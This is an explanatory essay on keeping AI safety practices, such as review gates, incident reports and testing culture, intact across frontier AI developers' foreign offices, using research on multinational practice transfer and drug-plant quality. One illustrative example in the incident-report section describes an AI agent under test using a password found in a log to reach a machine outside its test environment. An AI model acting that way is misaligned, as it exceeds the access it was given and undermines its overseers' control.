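# Keeping safety practices intact when frontier AI development is spread across foreign subsidiaries

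## Which AI work is done abroad, and which safety practices must travel with it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies that build such models, run their AI work from California and employ people in other countries to do part of it. The largest group abroad works in London. Others work, or will soon work, in Dublin, Singapore, Bengaluru and Delhi.

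Frontier developers also have rules meant to stop them from training or releasing a dangerous model carelessly. The central document is usually a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. People at the main office tend to write it, and it may not work as well in an office several thousand kilometres away, under other laws and among colleagues who rarely meet them. This practical problem is new to AI companies, but companies in older industries have faced it for decades.

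### Subsidiaries, captive centres and contractors

Headquarters is the parent company's main site, where managers usually write group-wide safety rules and make final decisions. A foreign subsidiary is a company in another country that the parent owns and controls. It is a separate legal entity with its own duties under local law, even when staff at both companies see themselves as working for one firm.

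A captive centre is a foreign site where the company's own employees do work for the whole group. Many other subsidiaries sell the group's products in one country, and some do both. OpenAI's British subsidiary does both, according to newly filed accounts reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). It develops commercial business in the UK and also carries out research and development, which it charges to its parent. The research is captive-centre work because people in London do it for the whole group.

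A company that outsources work buys it from another firm and controls it through a contract, which sets a specification and a price and may include a right to inspect. The company can also change suppliers later. The contractor's staff answer to their own managers and normally see only what the job requires. In a captive centre, by contrast, the parent decides whom to hire and promote, sets working methods directly, and can let staff use internal tools and unreleased models. Pay can also tie staff to the group. According to Ingham, £168m of the £258m that OpenAI's UK subsidiary spent on staff in 2025 was share-based compensation.

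Ownership removes some safety problems. For example, a captive centre has no contract to lose by admitting a fault. But ownership probably creates a problem too, because managers can easily assume that the group's rules are in force at a site simply because the group owns it, whereas a buyer expects to have to check on a contractor.

### Review gates, incident reports and safety culture

A review gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body has examined evidence and approved it. For example, before a company sells access to a newly trained model, testers might measure whether the model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A committee reads the results and approves the release or holds it back. If the testers work in London and the committee meets in San Francisco, the gate's effectiveness depends on what the committee learns about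 the tests, including unfinished runs and doubts that a tester would mention in conversation but leave out of a summary.

An incident report is a record of harm, a failed safeguard or a near miss that is sent to people who can act on it. For example, an engineer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to reach a machine outside the test environment. Nothing breaks, but the engineer writes down what happened and sends it to the team that can fix the security gap and check whether other agents have done the same. A message in the local office's chat would not be an incident report if nobody reading it could change the group's systems.

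Safety culture, which is harder to observe, is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat risk when no rule or supervisor is forcing them. For example, a researcher might see, the evening before a deadline, that a new model has scored strangely low on a test of dangerous capability. No rule requires a rerun. If colleagues in that office would rerun the test anyway, the researcher does so and tells the team lead that the result will be late, but in an office without that habit, the researcher submits the original score.

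A company can send gates and reporting procedures abroad in a document, but not the culture they depend on. A gate is of little use if the people preparing the evidence would rather not know the answer, and few people file reports when they expect to suffer for it. A site can also follow the procedures while few people there believe in them, which is called ceremonial adoption.

### Where the work is now

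The safety practices a foreign site most needs depend on its work, so it helps to sort sites by whether their staff train models and do core research, work on safety and evaluation, or apply finished models.

Training and core research abroad happen mainly in London. OpenAI opened an office there in 2023 and announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, it then employed about 30 researchers in the city, who had already contributed to the coding assistant Codex and the language model GPT-5.2. At least some of the work on OpenAI's next models will also be done there. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Training* is for a London-based researcher who will design new architectures for the company's flagship models, scale them up, and contribute to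 the infrastructure for training and running them. The researcher will work in the office three days a week and may work from home on the other two.

The published headcounts for this office differ because they cover different periods and groups of staff. Ingham's figure of 110 is the monthly average for 2025 across all jobs. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* put the London total at around 200 by April 2026, spread over research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. The 30 researchers were roughly one in seven of that total. The subsidiary reported research and development costs of £48.2m for 2024 and £117.8m for 2025, which suggests the office was already growing before the hub announcement.

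Anthropic is also growing in London. In June, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had taken space there for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city at the time. That implies some 200 employees. The figure doesn't separate research from other jobs, so it is weak evidence about where Anthropic does its core research.

OpenAI's plans for the hub also include safety and evaluation work, which matters more here than the headcount. The company said that London researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development and strengthen its data, evaluation, alignment and reliability work. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, and alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, used the same ownership language in City AM's *OpenAI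 backs London with hub expansion and new roles* and included work on safe model development.

It is unclear what "own" means. It might mean that London leads certain projects, or that people in London decide when a model has passed a test. Neither the announcement nor the job advertisement gives London staff the power to hold back a release. It does seem clear that evidence for decisions in San Francisco will increasingly come from Britain. OpenAI has argued elsewhere that responsible development needs safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". That is easy enough to arrange when the model builders and the testers share the London office, but when colleagues in California train the model, the two groups have to work together across an eight-hour time difference.

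Access can also fail for reasons outside the company's control. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's two most powerful models for all foreign nationals (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*). Anthropic could not enforce the order selectively, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks. If such an order covered a company's own employees, evaluators abroad could lose access to the model they were supposed to test. A safety process that relies on a foreign site needs a plan for losing that access.

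Work with finished models is more widely spread. OpenAI is building what it calls an applied AI lab in Dublin, where it has its European headquarters. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a deployment unit, where engineers help customers build on existing models. OpenAI opened its first such lab in Singapore in May 2026. Anthropic announced a similar plan for India in December. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026), a small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, national institutions and non-profits, alongside the company's global teams. *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the engineers will apply Anthropic's existing models to problems such as health care, farming and cyber defence, and will not pursue open-ended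 research.

These applied sites have little to do with the gates that govern training, but their staff are among the first to see a model fail in use. If a model gives a health worker in India a wrong answer in a local language, the engineer who hears of it may be in Bengaluru, while the people who can retrain the model are on another continent. The most important part of the safety framework for such a site is therefore the route for reporting failures.

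| Site | Work reported there | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London | Training research; data, evaluation, alignment and reliability work; also sales, support and policy | About 30 researchers in February 2026; about 200 staff in all in April; room for 544 from 2027 | Tech.eu; RTÉ |
| OpenAI, Dublin | European headquarters; applied lab in preparation | More than 120 staff in Ireland in October 2026; 450 new roles planned | Stan |
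| OpenAI, Singapore | Applied lab | About 200 staff planned | Stan |
| Anthropic, London | Not broken down | Room for 800, about four times the staff of June 2026 | Constantin |
| Anthropic, Bengaluru and Delhi | Applied lab, due in early 2027 | A small team | Faisal |
| Google DeepMind, UK (mainly London) | AI research and model development | About 2,000 staff of all kinds in February 2026 | Tech.eu |

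### Google DeepMind between London and California

Google's AI division is by far the largest operation in the table, and it is the best publicly documented case of frontier development split between two continents.

Until 2023 Google had two AI labs that operated independently: Google Brain, at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and DeepMind, which had its roots in London. That year Google merged them into Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as chief executive, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. The distance complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides of the Atlantic, according to unnamed insiders in *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

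In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. *Building for our AI future* says the move was meant to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group. The Responsible AI teams became closer to the model builders in reporting lines, not necessarily in location, since people in two countries were building the models. Google has reorganised again since then, so the teams may no longer be where the 2024 move put them.

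In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would move from London to California. He would answer to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the new role and to Hassabis in the old one, so as his influence over Google's models grew, he had a boss at each site. Oversight of Gemini, Google's main family of models, moved to California with him.

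On 5 August 2026 the company ended that double arrangement. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini development, reporting to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort, also moved from the UK to California, and some London veterans left the company. Google said London was still an important hub. It had recently unveiled a new office there, and Hassabis will stay in the city to work on vision and strategy.

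Accounts differ on why Google changed its AI leadership. In the memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, added a less comfortable account that begins with the extra control Hassabis demanded and won after an image-generation failure in 2024. Nolan pointed out that the next flagship model was months late and that rivals had hired away senior researchers. Google did not blame delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters treated the move as an attempt to go faster, which fits the timing, but several causes may well have contributed.

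This case is only suggestive about safety practices. The complaints were about slow decisions and frustrated staff, and none of these reports describes a skipped safety review or a warning lost between London and Mountain View. They do indicate that sharing an owner and a name was not enough for the two sites to make decisions as one organization, even after three years, and that Google eventually responded by putting the decision-makers in one place. Gates probably face the same difficulty, because a gate is also a decision that needs evidence from one group and approval from another.

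The August change could help or harm safety. The people in charge of Gemini can now settle questions in person, but any evaluators still in London are further from those discussions than before. So is Hassabis, who told staff that getting the next steps towards artificial general intelligence right was critical for humanity, and who no longer runs the lab from day to day.

There is no good reason to assume that a company's headquarters is more careful about safety than its foreign offices. For three years, the chief executive of Google's merged lab came from the London side. OpenAI's London office is due to take on much of the work of assessing whether models are safe. In such a company, the more likely failure may be that the London office finds a problem and the California headquarters does not act on it. Chen acknowledged that OpenAI has hired from Google DeepMind, so some people in its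 London office may have learned how to handle a safety review there. It is unknown whether their habits are better or worse than those in San Francisco, and it would be equally unfounded to assume that the foreign site is the stronger one.

### What nobody has measured

Outsiders can work out where people are and roughly what they do at these sites from leases, headcounts, job advertisements, filed accounts and changes in job titles. No published study appears to compare safety practices across sites within an AI company. Outsiders cannot find out how many incident reports came from London compared with San Francisco, how often a safety gate stopped work at each site, how long a warning took to reach someone who could act, or whether staff at both sites feel equally free to object. The companies may hold some of this information.

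Even full access would not yet resolve much. Anthropic's India lab has not opened, and OpenAI announced its London hub less than a year ago. With about 30 researchers at a site, a difference of two or three incident reports a year could easily be due to chance.

The alternative is to learn from industries that have spread risky or intricate work over many countries for a long time, and whose regulators, courts and accident investigators have left records of what happened. None of them is a close match:

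- Software companies come nearest in the daily work, since engineers at distant sites change the same code. Most of their faults cost money and time, where a frontier model might do far worse.
- Drug and chemical manufacturers handle hazards that can kill, and inspectors visit their foreign plants. But a plant may repeat one process for years, while an AI company replaces its models every few months.
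- Banks have had small groups of highly paid specialists abroad whose work headquarters only partly understood, which is uncomfortably like a research hub.
- Airlines and aircraft makers have long experience of reporting near misses across borders, with far more agreement on what a near miss is than AI developers have.

Evidence from these industries about how people report, defer and decide at a distance probably applies fairly well to AI companies, but evidence about particular technical safeguards, such as pressure valves or trading limits, applies much less.

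## How a subsidiary adopts, alters or empties a headquarters practice

Practice transfer means introducing at one site a way of working that the company already uses at another. Management researchers have studied it in multinationals for decades, largely because foreign sites often do something other than what headquarters told them to.

Suppose headquarters issues a rule that testers must rerun any dangerous-capability test that gives a surprising score. Before anyone can follow it, managers at the foreign site have to decide what counts as surprising, whose budget pays for the extra computing time and whether a deadline is a good enough reason to skip a rerun. Staff then do what their managers ask, which may be more or less than headquarters intended. Over the following months, some staff come to think that reruns catch real errors and would do them unprompted, while others see them as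 a chore imposed from abroad.

Much of the alteration happens while managers interpret the rule. They may adopt only the parts they expect their staff to accept, tell headquarters that a rule is in force when it is not, or simply wait. In *The dynamic response process to conflicting institutional demands*, a study of an e-commerce subsidiary in sub-Saharan Africa, managers sometimes postponed or tested demands from their European headquarters before deciding how to respond. Such a delay could matter a good deal to an AI company, which may have replaced a test before a foreign site has decided how to run it.

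Some alterations are harmless. A rule requiring staff to name the colleague who made an error might break local employment law, and a version without names could work just as well. One aerospace group decided in advance which parts of a practice its sites could change. But the altered version has to serve the original purpose, and local managers can judge that only if they know the purpose.

### Doing it and believing in it

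In 1999 the management scholar Tatiana Kostova distinguished implementing a practice, which means carrying out its visible steps, from internalising it, which means believing it is worth doing and doing it for its purpose. Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues (2026), in *Practice adoption in MNCS*, asked 130 managers in a Swiss-based multinational about both. The correlation between the two was 0.41, so a manager's score on one accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the other. A company that checks whether a site follows the steps therefore learns fairly little about whether people there believe in them.

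Belief in a practice probably matters more for a dangerous-capability test than for an expenses procedure, because no rule can list every odd result that should make a tester stop. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, draw a similar distinction between acceptance and implementation, and argue that researchers have attributed too much to conscious decisions. A tester who never rereads failed runs may never have decided against it, because nobody in that office does it and the question has not come up.

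### A parent and a host country to satisfy

Institutional duality means that a subsidiary must answer both to its parent and to the laws, norms and habits of its host country. These demands can conflict. For example, headquarters may want engineers to challenge a senior colleague's test result in an open meeting, in a country where people find that insulting. One response is to follow the practice in form only. *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, a study of a government development agency's foreign offices, suggests that this can keep relations harmonious with both headquarters and the host country. The people doing it may therefore see it more as tact than as dishonesty.

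The best-known test of how subsidiaries respond to this position is Kostova and Roth's *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations* (2002). It used data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 sites of one multinational in ten countries. The practice was quality management, a set of routines for finding and removing the causes of defects. The study is more relevant here than most because people doing safety testing also have to look for faults in their own group's work.

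Kostova and Roth measured implementation with nine questions and internalisation with seven. Kunisch and colleagues reused both scales with small changes. In their version, the implementation questions cover, for instance, how fully operational a practice is at the site and whether employees use it as intended. The internalisation questions cover whether people care about the practice and its future, and whether they would put in more effort than the job normally requires.

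Two sets of conditions were expected to explain the answers. The first was the host country's institutional profile, which covers its regulations, shared knowledge and norms. Quality management should be easier for a site where the law demands it, schools teach it and professionals respect it. The second was the site's relationship with its parent, meaning how much it depended on the parent, trusted it and identified with it as part of the same organisation.

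Dependence should affect adoption differently from trust and identification. A site that needs the parent's money has a reason to show that it complies, even if nobody there sees the point of the practice. Staff who trust the parent have a reason to assume that the practice has a point, and staff who identify with the parent see the practice as partly their own. Ceremonial adoption therefore seems most likely at a site that is dependent and distrustful. OpenAI's London office depends on its parent for money, but it is unknown whether its staff trust the parent's judgement on safety.

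Kostova and Roth found general support for their model. Later work complicates that result. A test among international joint ventures, *Institutional profile, absorptive capacity and internalization of international joint venture foreign parent*, supported the predictions about a host country's regulations and norms. Stavrou, Parry and colleagues (2023) looked beyond quality management in *Institutional duality and human resource management practice in foreign subsidiaries of multinationals*, examining how institutional context affects which employment practices subsidiaries pursue. In *Institutional Theory in the Study of Multinational Corporations* (2008), Kostova, Roth and Dacin complained that a narrow set of ideas had come to dominate research on multinationals.

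### One test at four sites

A subsidiary can follow a practice's steps (implementation) and believe in its value (internalisation), each to a high or low degree. Kostova and Roth called the four resulting patterns of adoption active (both high), ceremonial (only implementation high), assent (only internalisation high) and minimal (both low).

Four imaginary sites must test whether a new model can break into computer systems. Headquarters has given them all the same procedure, which requires testers to give the model 200 tasks, read 40 of the failed attempts to find out why the model failed, and send the score and any doubts to the review gate. If the model solves at least 35% of the tasks, the company must add safeguards before release.

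All four sites also have the same hidden fault. A tool in the test setup cuts out during 60 of the 200 tasks, so the model fails those whatever its ability. It solves 50 of the other 140, for a score of 25%. With the tool repaired, it would solve 80 of the 200, or 40%.

| Site | What staff do | What an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Active (high implementation, high internalisation) | They read the failed attempts, notice the faulty tool, repair it and run the test again. They report 40%, two days late. | A complete file with a missed deadline, a second run and an explanation for both |
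| Ceremonial (high implementation, low internalisation) | They run all 200 tasks, open 40 failed attempts without really reading them and report 25% on time. | A complete and punctual file that mentions no doubts |
| Assent (low implementation, high internalisation) | They have computing time for only 100 tasks. They read every failure, find the faulty tool and tell headquarters not to trust the score. | Half the runs missing and an unsigned form, but testers who can explain what went wrong |
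| Minimal (low implementation, low internalisation) | They run 100 tasks, read nothing and report about 25%. | Half the runs missing, and nobody who can say what the test is for |

An auditor who worked only from the files would probably rate the ceremonial site highest, because the active site missed its deadline. But the model would pass on the ceremonial site's test score without the safeguards it needs. The assent site would get a warning, although its testers found the fault and lack only computing time. To tell these sites apart, the auditor would have to go through a failed attempt with a tester or repeat part of the test.

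Real sites fit the four patterns less neatly, because both scales are continuous and a site's pattern depends on where the researcher divides each scale. Kunisch and colleagues divide at the average, so a unit just above it falls in the same group as one far above it.

### Policy, practice and result

Ceremonial adoption can last for years. It then becomes a case of decoupling, a lasting gap between a formal policy and what people do, or between what they do and the result the policy was meant to produce.

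The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977. As Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) summarise it in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, an organisation that faces incompatible outside expectations adopts inconsistent standards that it cannot carry out at the same time. The gap between policy and practice suits everyone, because outsiders choose not to look closely. Later writers described executives as more cynical, exploiting outsiders' inability to see inside the company. Distance makes this easier. Crilly and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the charity Christian Aid on British American Tobacco, which had formal health and safety policies while its labourers in Brazil and Kenya lacked protective clothing.

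By 2012, when Bromley and Powell published *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, demands for accountability and transparency had spread, and it had become harder for organisations to adopt a policy and ignore it. The gap between practice and result therefore deserves more attention, where an organisation does exactly what its policy requires but the policy does not achieve its aim.

A company can find a gap between policy and practice by comparing the rule with what people do, but the other gap needs a different check. The active site in the example follows the rule, yet it could easily have this second gap. If the 200 tasks no longer resemble the way attackers work, its testers can run them carefully and sincerely and still miss the danger. Believing in the test might even make this worse, because it gives them less reason to question it. The error then lies with whoever wrote the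 test, usually at headquarters, and a foreign site may be the first to notice it.

### Evasion and confusion

Crilly and colleagues asked why some companies carry out their policies much more fully than others under the same outside pressure. They chose 17 multinationals in seven industries and sorted them into groups of two or three with similar size and reach. Each group had at least one company that put its social responsibility policies into practice and one that largely did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and trade unionists.

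All 17 companies had the right documents. Joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct, did not show how much a company did in practice. Sixteen had joined, and the one that had not was among those that did the most.

Three of the companies deliberately evaded their own policies. Their industries made it fairly easy to hide what they did. Their executives saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk, and disagreed about what it required. In all three, the unit in charge of it was part of communications or corporate relations, and so focused on outside audiences. A compliance executive at a mining company said he would love to see colleagues take safety and the environment more seriously, but that these concerns were out of scope because the company's bottom line was strictly financial.

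At three other companies, Crilly and colleagues found little sign of intent. Outsiders wanted conflicting things from these companies, managers disagreed about what the policy meant, and regional or business units worked out their own answers. The researchers call this "muddling through". One regional head dropped a project with an education ministry, arguing that it lacked local acceptance. At another company, a campaigner who had visited its factories in China said that even headquarters staff did not know enough about conditions there.

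Evasion and confusion together account for a little over half of the decoupling in the sample, by the researchers' own measure, so there must be other causes. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If a site is evading a rule, someone needs to check what it does, but more inspection of a confused site would find the gap without closing it, because managers need to agree on what the rule means.

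AI companies seem vulnerable to both evasion and differing interpretations of a safety practice. Evasion is easy because outsiders can see very little of how a developer tests its models. People inside and outside the companies also disagree about what responsible development requires, so a London team and a San Francisco team could each follow the safety framework in good faith and do different things.

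### When headquarters does not mean it

Collings and Dick (2011), in *The relationship between ceremonial adoption of popular management practices and the motivation*, questioned the assumption that headquarters wants the practice to work. They studied one American multinational, using material from the Irish part of an international research project. Most earlier researchers had assumed that a parent company transfers a practice to make subsidiaries more efficient or easier to compare. If the practice then failed to take hold, they looked for a conflict between global and local requirements.

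Collings and Dick argue that a parent may also transfer practices meant to prevent longer-term economic and social losses, then put little effort into making them work. Ceremonial adoption can then happen even if the subsidiary does not resist. Local managers can see which instructions come with money and follow-up questions and which come only with a document. If they respond half-heartedly to a rule the parent barely supports, they have understood its priorities correctly.

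The parent's wishes may be unclear to the people carrying them out. Managers in the case disagreed about who had wanted permanent contracts for staff. One said the chief executive had pushed for them, while another remembered the corporate side resisting until a tight Irish labour market led it to agree.

This argument applies well to safety rules. A safety test takes time and computing power now, while the harm it prevents might have come years later and might have fallen on people outside the company. A parent company's leaders can sincerely want to prevent that harm and still reward only the managers who ship on time. Staff at a foreign site hear few of the conversations at headquarters, so they have to infer the company's priorities from budgets, promotions and the questions senior people ask. If nobody in San Francisco ever asks about the 40 failed attempts, testers elsewhere will conclude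 that the attempts don't matter.

Collings and Dick studied employment practices at one company, and they say only that this may happen. Kunisch and colleagues offer a partial check, because the company they studied had sorted its own practices into those that prevent losses, such as compliance rules, and those that create value. Managers reported about as much implementation and internalisation of one kind as of the other. This is evidence against the simple claim that people take protective rules less seriously, but the study did not measure how hard headquarters had pushed each practice, which is the point at issue. The researchers also report that self-confident managers made more difference to belief in value-creating practices. That finding is shaky because the p-value is 0.041 in the text but 0.067 in the regression table, and the usual cut-off is 0.05.

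Crilly and colleagues' scores for 17 companies are more encouraging. In ten of them, executives stressed reducing risk over finding opportunities, which is how most people would describe a safety framework. Managers at six of those ten largely agreed on what the company's responsibilities were. Three of the six carried out their policies consistently, two did so in part and one did not. Of the four without such agreement, none carried out its policies consistently, one did so in part and three did not. Ten companies are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a protective policy can work when managers share a view of what it is for. An executive at one of the successful companies, a chemicals group, thought that such agreement had to start centrally, close to the top, before the company could roll it out.

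### The managers in between

A single manager is usually responsible for putting a headquarters rule into practice at a subsidiary, and Kunisch and colleagues studied managers in that position at a Swiss company. The company had about 14,000 employees and subsidiaries in six European countries, including Switzerland. Headquarters had issued 24 practices, among them a financial reporting procedure and a system for managing customer relations, and had made a manager in each subsidiary unit responsible for adopting them. The researchers surveyed these managers in April and May 2013, and 82% replied.

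The study focused mainly on core self-evaluations, a psychological measure of how worthy, capable and in control people feel. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher reported about 0.27 standard deviations more implementation and 0.20 more internalisation. These effects are modest, but they imply that how fully a subsidiary adopts a rule depends partly on which manager receives it. The researchers caution that very confident managers may also resist a practice they think is wrong for their site. That seems quite likely in a research hub full of senior scientists, and sometimes their objections will be right.

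Written rules and strict enforcement were associated with more implementation of the practice and more belief in it. There was no sign in this company that heavy rules bred cynicism. The manager's personality also seemed to matter less where rules were strong, though that result fell just short of the usual statistical threshold. This is one reason to use plain, enforced rules for a review gate, where a company does not want the outcome to vary with the manager.

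Managers' personal ties to headquarters had no clear link with either outcome by themselves. The researchers measured these ties by whether a manager had a mentor at headquarters, had worked there for more than a year, visited at least monthly or had attended corporate training. Self-confident managers believed in the practice markedly more than less confident ones if they had many such ties, but hardly more if they had few. Sending people to headquarters may therefore help most if they will argue for the practice when they return.

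The study does not support the idea that foreign subsidiaries' commitment to headquarters practices weakens with cultural distance. Managers in countries culturally further from Switzerland reported more belief in those practices than managers in closer countries. But the more distant subsidiaries were also much smaller, and six countries are too few to separate the effect of size from that of distance.

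### Limits of the survey evidence

These surveys rely on self-reports, and staff at a ceremonial site have good reason to give the same answers as staff at an active one. Kunisch and colleagues promised anonymity, which helps, but the company's chief executive had announced the survey, and the managers were describing practices they were personally responsible for. Kostova and Roth's data are better in this respect because they include thousands of employees who were not managers.

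People at headquarters and subsidiary managers can describe the same practices differently even when both answer honestly. Kunisch and colleagues asked both groups to rate how far written rules governed the practices, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.19. With so little agreement, neither group's description is a safe guide to what happens at the site.

Both studies also measured everything at about the same time, so they cannot establish cause and effect. Trust in the parent may help a practice take hold, but a practice that works may equally build trust. Comparisons of matched drug plants avoid some of these problems by using inspectors' findings, which do not depend on what staff say they believe.

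Every subsidiary in the Swiss company was within two hours' travel of headquarters, while London is much further from San Francisco. Most of the company's practices were ordinary office procedures that might stay the same for years, but a test for one frontier model may need rewriting for the next. People doing AI work can probably also follow a rule without believing in it, and the parent's own conduct probably affects whether they believe in it, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

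Kunisch and colleagues suggest that future studies should ask people how they use a practice and also examine digital traces of that use. AI companies are well placed to do this, since their testing software can record who opened which failed run and for how long. Such records would help identify a tester who opens 40 files in two minutes, but would be less useful for identifying one who reads all 40 and no longer expects to find anything.

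## What happens to quality when one company works in two countries

Several researchers have used inspectors' findings and records of software failures, rather than surveys, to compare sites in different places. The most useful comparisons are between sites with the same owner. If a plant abroad does worse than another company's plant at home, the other company may simply be better run.

### Matched drug plants

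*Quality risk in offshore manufacturing* (Gray, Roth and Leiblein, 2011) paired 30 drug plants in Puerto Rico with 30 on the US mainland. The plants in each pair had the same parent company and made products in the same industrial category. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*, the pairs came from 16 American companies that owned and managed the plants, all of which were established. Most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, but it is a US territory, so the same regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversaw every plant.

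The researchers measured quality risk, a plant's tendency to break good manufacturing practice, which is the set of precautions that make a defective drug less likely. They used FDA inspections from 1994 to 2007, and inspectors followed the same protocols in both places. Each inspection ended with no action, voluntary action on minor problems, or official action, which required the plant to correct major problems under threat of sanctions. Four experts devised a scoring system for these outcomes. One had worked at the FDA for 34 years, and the others had long experience of quality control at major manufacturers, according to Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011).

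On average, the Puerto Rican plants had a significantly higher quality risk than their mainland partners. Gray said the practical difference for patients was small, with a slightly greater but still very low chance of getting a bad drug. Companies have more reason to worry, since one bad batch can lead to a costly recall.

Gray, Roth and Leiblein then tested some obvious explanations for the gap, but none accounted for it. The hypotheses were that plants further from headquarters get less attention, plants in areas with poorer schooling hire less capable staff, and plants with few similar factories nearby struggle to find experienced workers. Ohio State University's *Assessing The Quality Risk of Offshore Manufacturing* lists distance and schooling among the findings, but these seem to be the researchers' initial hypotheses.

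The researchers concluded that the most plausible remaining cause was that knowledge was hard to transfer from headquarters to the plant and hard to keep there. Much of the knowledge needed to run a clean plant is tacit, meaning people have it but can't easily write it down. For example, an operator can read in a manual to stop the line if a powder looks wrong, but learns what "wrong" looks like from someone who has seen it. One manager in Puerto Rico told Gray, "No one here knows what it looks like to run a world-class operation."

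As Pharma Manufacturing's *Knowledge Transfer and Minimizing Risk* (2011) summarises the argument, staff at a distant plant may also be tempted by a small, quiet breach, because headquarters finds it hard to watch them and following a procedure can delay a delivery. They are more likely to give in if the process is unstable, because they keep meeting situations in which following the rule causes more trouble than bending it. AI development is very unstable by this standard.

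The researchers inferred this by eliminating other explanations and did not directly observe a failure to transfer knowledge. Any unmeasured difference between Puerto Rico and the mainland could have produced the same gap. Gray acknowledged that they couldn't rule out something unique to the island.

Puerto Rico's drug industry association rejected the explanation as "subjective and speculative", as reported in News is my Business' *PIA balks at ‘subjective’ pharma quality study*. The association's chairman, also a general manager at GlaxoSmithKline, pointed to more than 40 years of local experience in taking on complex products. The association had an obvious interest, and GlaxoSmithKline had received a federal fine over its own plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. Still, the point about experience is fair, and it makes it unlikely that the plants were behind merely because they were new, though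 it doesn't undermine the inspection results.

### Language and national culture

Evidence from other countries can help show whether Puerto Rico is a special case. In *The Effect of Language Differences and National Culture on Operational Process Compliance*, Gray and Massimino (2014) studied an international sample of drug plants, most of them in Western countries. Plants in places with a different language from headquarters consistently complied less well with required processes. The researchers found only limited evidence that national culture directly affected compliance. Plants whose culture closely matched that of headquarters sometimes complied better, depending on which aspect of culture was compared.

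The language result makes it less likely that the Puerto Rican gap was peculiar to Puerto Rico. The weak result for culture agrees with the Swiss survey by Kunisch and colleagues, in which managers in culturally distant countries were no less committed to headquarters practices. This is mildly reassuring for AI companies, because staff in London, Dublin, Singapore and Bengaluru can all work with colleagues in California in English. Language would be a bigger concern at a research site in Tokyo or Paris.

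### Why totals by country mislead

Nearly three quarters of the serious quality lapses that the FDA found in fiscal years 2009 to 2014 were in the US, according to Pink Sheet's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US*. But the agency carried out far more inspections there. Inspections in Asia were somewhat more likely than those in the US to turn up a serious problem, and those in Europe were much less likely.

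Suppose inspectors make 900 visits to home plants and find serious faults on 10% of them, and make 200 visits to foreign plants and find serious faults on 12%. That is 90 findings at home and 24 abroad. Home plants account for 79% of serious findings, even though inspectors are more likely to find a serious fault on a visit to a foreign plant.

Rates are a better comparison than totals, but they also depend on which sites inspectors visit. In the year to September 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the US ended in official action, compared with 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The US accounted for about 152 of the roughly 232 such outcomes. This was the first of these reports to include makers of medical gases. Nearly all of them are in the US, where they make up half of all drug manufacturing sites, so including them may have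 changed the US rate considerably.

Other FDA measures put India last. In slides from an industry workshop, Smith and Ham (2025) reported that the most recent outcome for 13% of Indian facilities at the end of fiscal 2024 was official action, the highest share of any region. They cautioned that a site's compliance may not directly reflect the quality of its products. The FDA also used to score sites from 1 to 10 based on a decade of inspections. In 2018, American and European sites averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points more than Chinese and Indian ones, according to RAPS's *OPQ Reports on State of Drug Quality in FY2018*.

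All these figures combine sites from different companies, so they can't show what happens when one company works in two countries. They are more useful as a warning against ranking a company's offices by incident reports, because the office that runs the most tests or looks hardest for faults would probably rank worst.

### Windows Vista

Software offers a larger sample. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied the Windows Vista operating system. A few thousand Microsoft developers wrote it in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America, without outside contractors. Vista consisted of more than 3,000 program files, and Microsoft recorded how often each one failed in the six months after release.

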